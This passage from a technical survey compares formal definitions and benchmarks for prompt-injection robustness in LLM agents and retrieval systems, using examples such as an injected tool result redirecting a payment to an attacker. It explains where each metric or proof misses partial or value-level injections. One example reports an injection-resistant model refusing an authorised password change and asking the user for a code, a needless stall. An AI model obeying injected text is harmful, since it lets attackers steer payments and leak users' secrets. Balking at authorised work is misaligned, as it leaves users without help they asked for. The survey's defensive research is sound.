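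The equality has no tolerance, and Dhouib and colleagues use it as an ideal to train towards. A frozen copy of the model generates small tool-use tasks, solves them, and then writes injections for the tool results without access to the user's request. They train a second copy, given either the clean or the injected version of each task, to reproduce the frozen copy's next-token probabilities on the clean version.

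Many of these tasks require the model to follow legitimate guidance in a tool result, because earlier training methods had made models less likely to follow any. In one of Dhouib and colleagues' examples, the user authorises a password change and tells the agent to complete it without help. The original model uses its tools to fetch the verification code and completes the change, while a model trained to resist injections stops and asks the user for the code.

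On AgentDojo, the training reduced the attack success rate for a Gemma model from 39.5 to 1.0 per cent and raised utility under attack from 64.0 to 80.5 per cent. Benign utility fell by 1 percentage point, compared with 7 for SecAlign++, a later version of SecAlign that was about as robust. The training also changed the model's ordinary answers very little. On 500 harmless questions, its most probable next token matched the original model's at 99.3 per cent of positions. But the attackers did not adapt their text to the defended model, so the results don't show how close the model comes to the ideal against attackers who adapt.

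### Moving an instruction into the data

An older score uses obedience as its point of comparison. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, take a task s, some data d and an extra instruction x, called a probe. They place the probe first in the data and then in the instructions, and compare the model's outputs. If g(s, d) is the model's output distribution, the separation score is the average of

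D(g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d)),

where D measures the difference between two distributions. A model that ignores where the probe came from scores 0, and a higher score means better separation.

Nobody can compute this average directly, so researchers use a practical version that involves checking the model's output for a telltale word. In one test case, the task is to judge the sentiment of a passage about a product launch, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. The word "murder" will almost certainly appear if the model answers the probe, and almost certainly won't if the model analyses the probe as text. The score is based only on cases where the word appears when the probe is given as an instruction. It is the share of those cases where the word doesn't appear when the probe is given as data. On a dataset of 9,160 test cases, no model achieved high separation. Prompt engineering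 and fine-tuning either helped little or made the models less useful.

The score handles partial injection badly because it checks for full obedience instead of comparing the agent's action with what it would have done without the probe. Suppose the payment is $100, the probe is "add 2 per cent to the payment", and the telltale figure is 102. If the probe appears in a tool result and makes the agent send $101, the figure is absent and the case counts as perfect separation. The score also counts dropping the probe's text as success, which the benchmark by Hermon and colleagues avoids.

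*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that rotates the embedding of every data token by a fixed 90 degrees, so the same word has a different embedding depending on whether it is part of an instruction or part of the data. This raised separation scores by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points across six models. The average attack success rate fell from 14.7 to 4.9 per cent on one benchmark but only from 45 to 36 per cent on another, so a large gain in separation can come with only a modest drop in successful attacks.

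### Limiting the number of corrupted documents

Another approach bounds how many documents the attacker controls and then works out the worst they can do. It applies to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search finds k passages relevant to a question and the model answers from them. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, assume that the attacker writes at most k′ of the passages, with any content at all. The system is τ-robust on a question if

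M(answer, reference answer) ≥ τ for every choice of k′ malicious passages,

where M scores the answer, for instance 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

RobustRAG answers the question from each passage separately and then combines the answers. When there are only a few possible answers, it can take a vote. An attacker who controls k′ passages can add at most k′ votes to the runner-up, so the attacker can't change the winning answer if it leads by more than k′ votes among the other passages.

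Suppose ten directories list Alice's account number and an attacker controls one of them. If seven of the honest directories give the right number and two give an old one, the right number leads by five and the attacker can't change the result. This protects against a forged number as well as an order to pay Mallory. But if the number appears only in the bank's own record, anyone who controls that record can redirect the payment. Xiang and colleagues note that the task makes sense only when useful honest passages outnumber malicious ones.

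For free text, RobustRAG counts how many of the separate answers contain each keyword, then has the model write a final answer from the common keywords alone. If a keyword must appear in at least three answers to be kept, and one passage is malicious, the attacker can only affect keywords found in exactly two honest answers, because those found in more are always kept and those found in fewer never are. With three such keywords, the attacker can produce at most eight sets of keywords, which is 3 bits of influence. The certification procedure runs the model on every possible set and takes the worst score as τ. Like channel capacity, this method counts the attacker's options, but it also scores the result of each one.

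On the RealtimeQA dataset, RobustRAG answered 71 per cent of questions correctly without an attack, compared with 69 per cent for an ordinary system. It could guarantee a correct answer on 38 per cent, whatever the attacker wrote, while the ordinary system could guarantee none. Most of the experiments allow one malicious passage in ten. The certification procedure requires the honest passages and the right answer, so it certifies performance on a test set. A live system that takes a simple vote can still check whether the winning answer leads by more than 2k′ votes. If it does, replacing k′ passages could not have changed the winner, because each replacement changes the lead by at most two votes.

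Later systems also combine separate answers, but in different ways. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) samples more often from sources it treats as reliable, and its guarantee holds with high probability instead of certainty. *PRA-RAG* (2026) draws several sets of three passages from the eight retrieved and combines their embeddings. In its default test, one of the eight passages is malicious.

Differential privacy gives a limit of the same kind for every event at once. A system satisfies it if adding or removing any one document changes the probability of every set A of outputs by a limited factor:

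P(A | with the document) ≤ e^ε · P(A | without it) + δ,

and the same with the two sides exchanged. Here ε limits a ratio, not a difference, and δ is a small extra allowance. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) uses the condition to stop an attacker from finding out whether a document is in a private collection.

The condition would limit injections very strongly. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, a document could raise the chance of paying Mallory from 1 per cent to only 1.1 per cent. But the condition would also block honest lookups. Without the bank's record, the agent has about a 1 in 10¹⁰ chance of guessing Alice's ten-digit number, and with the record it should pay that number almost every time. Allowing this increase requires an ε of about 23 (the same 33 bits as before, in natural units), and an ε that large would also let a forged record through.

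Long outputs make the trade-off worse because the allowances for successive tokens add up. At 0.1 per token, 100 tokens have a total allowance of 10, which lets the probability of the whole output change by a factor of up to about 22,000. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a method of clipping one document's effect on the token scores, and calls accuracy under a limited privacy allowance an unsolved problem, especially for long texts.

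### Comparing the attack with the task itself

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, does without both ε and a list of forbidden events. The standard is a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same safeguards but never obeys untrusted text. An agent leaks the difference between two secrets, σ₁ and σ₂, if some attacker input makes its visible behaviour depend on which secret it holds. The real agent is relatively secure if

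(σ₁, σ₂) leaks from the real agent ⇒ (σ₁, σ₂) leaks from the reference agent

for every pair of secrets. The attacker may use different inputs for the two agents.

For example, suppose Alice lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An email that gets the agent to send the calendar without asking for a meeting does no extra damage, because a genuine request would have obtained it too. An email that also gets the agent to send a password reset code does extra damage, because no meeting request would make the reference agent send one. Noninterference would reject both cases, and would also reject sending the calendar in response to a genuine meeting request.

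Dongol proved or refuted relative security for 25 small example agents, using the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to check every step. A more general theorem establishes that, for every plan, injections leak nothing extra if, when the agent first reads untrusted text, the safeguards permanently withdraw all the tools that an injection could call. The theorem assumes that the plan is fixed in advance, that each injection causes a single tool call, and that the secrets do not affect when the model obeys an injection. It covers leaks through the content of the messages the attacker sees, but not through their timing.

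Because the definition compares secrets in pairs, it can miss large differences in how much information is revealed. Suppose a task lets the attacker guess a four-digit PIN and replies only whether the guess is right. The attacker could tell any two PINs apart by guessing one of them. An injection that reveals the whole PIN therefore counts as secure, even though it reveals 13.3 bits, whereas a single guess reveals about 0.0015 bits on average. Dongol gives a stricter version that excludes this case by requiring the reference agent's input to be chosen independently of the secret.

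The definition covers leaks, not harmful actions, so it doesn't apply to the payment to Mallory. An integrity version might accept an action whenever some untrusted input would make the reference agent take it. If the plan fixes the amount at $100, this version would correctly reject the 2 per cent handling charge. But it would accept a payment to Mallory caused by an injected order, because the reference agent would also pay Mallory if a record listed Mallory's number as Alice's.

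### Proving the actions and measuring the text

Shkolnikov (2026), in *Composable Trust for Language Models*, proves a guarantee about what the system does, but not about what the model writes. Each input gets a trust level based on the channel it arrives on: the operator, the user, documents or the web. A program outside the model takes the operation from the most trusted input and allows an action only if the inputs that control it are trusted enough. A value computed from several inputs gets the lowest of their levels, as under MITRE's low-water mark policy. Shkolnikov checked all 8,729 configurations up to a certain size and found none in which untrusted text changed the operation or authorised an action. A further argument extends the result to any number of inputs.

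The guarantee doesn't cover the wording of an answer. To protect the wording, the model first rewrites untrusted text as plain facts, then reads it with a label showing its trust level. With Gemma 4 26B, this raised the share of injections resisted from 27 to 94 per cent and lowered the quality score on harmless tasks from 77 to 73 per cent. The model resisted 87 per cent of injections from attackers who adapted to the defence, but this was tested on only 30 scenarios for each type of attacker. In one failure, the model wrote a haiku when the operator had asked for a summary of the relationship between two characters.

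In the payment example, Shkolnikov's proof rules out a transfer requested only in the tool result. However, untrusted text may still supply a value that an authorised operation uses. If the system treats the account number as such a value, a forged record can send Alice's $100 to Mallory without contradicting the proof.

### Who supplies the standard

As with attack success rates, tests can refute a condition that covers all attacks but can't confirm it. The provable conditions avoid this problem by restricting the attacker, the system or the kind of harm. Alpay and Alpay leave the value of ε to whoever applies their definition, and most of the other definitions have no comparable number.

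| Condition | Source of the reference behaviour | Source of the forbidden event | Tolerance | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-bounded noninterference | tester's harmless input with the same permitted information | policy author | ε, set by the policy author | tests can only refute it |
| unchanged outcomes | original model without the attack | benchmark's checks for S and A | none | tests can only refute it |
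| separation score | same model with the probe as an instruction | dataset's telltale word | none, since the score only ranks models | tests on the dataset |
| certified retrieval | dataset's reference answer | any answer scoring below τ | k′ and τ, set by the evaluator | calculation for each question |
| differential privacy | same system without the document | every event | ε and δ, set by the operator | proof about the mechanism |
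| relative security | same plan with a model that never obeys untrusted text | any leak the reference agent doesn't have | none | proof about a formal model of the agent |
| proved control of actions | operator's instructions and trust levels | an action without trusted authority | none for actions; none stated for text | proof for actions, tests for text |
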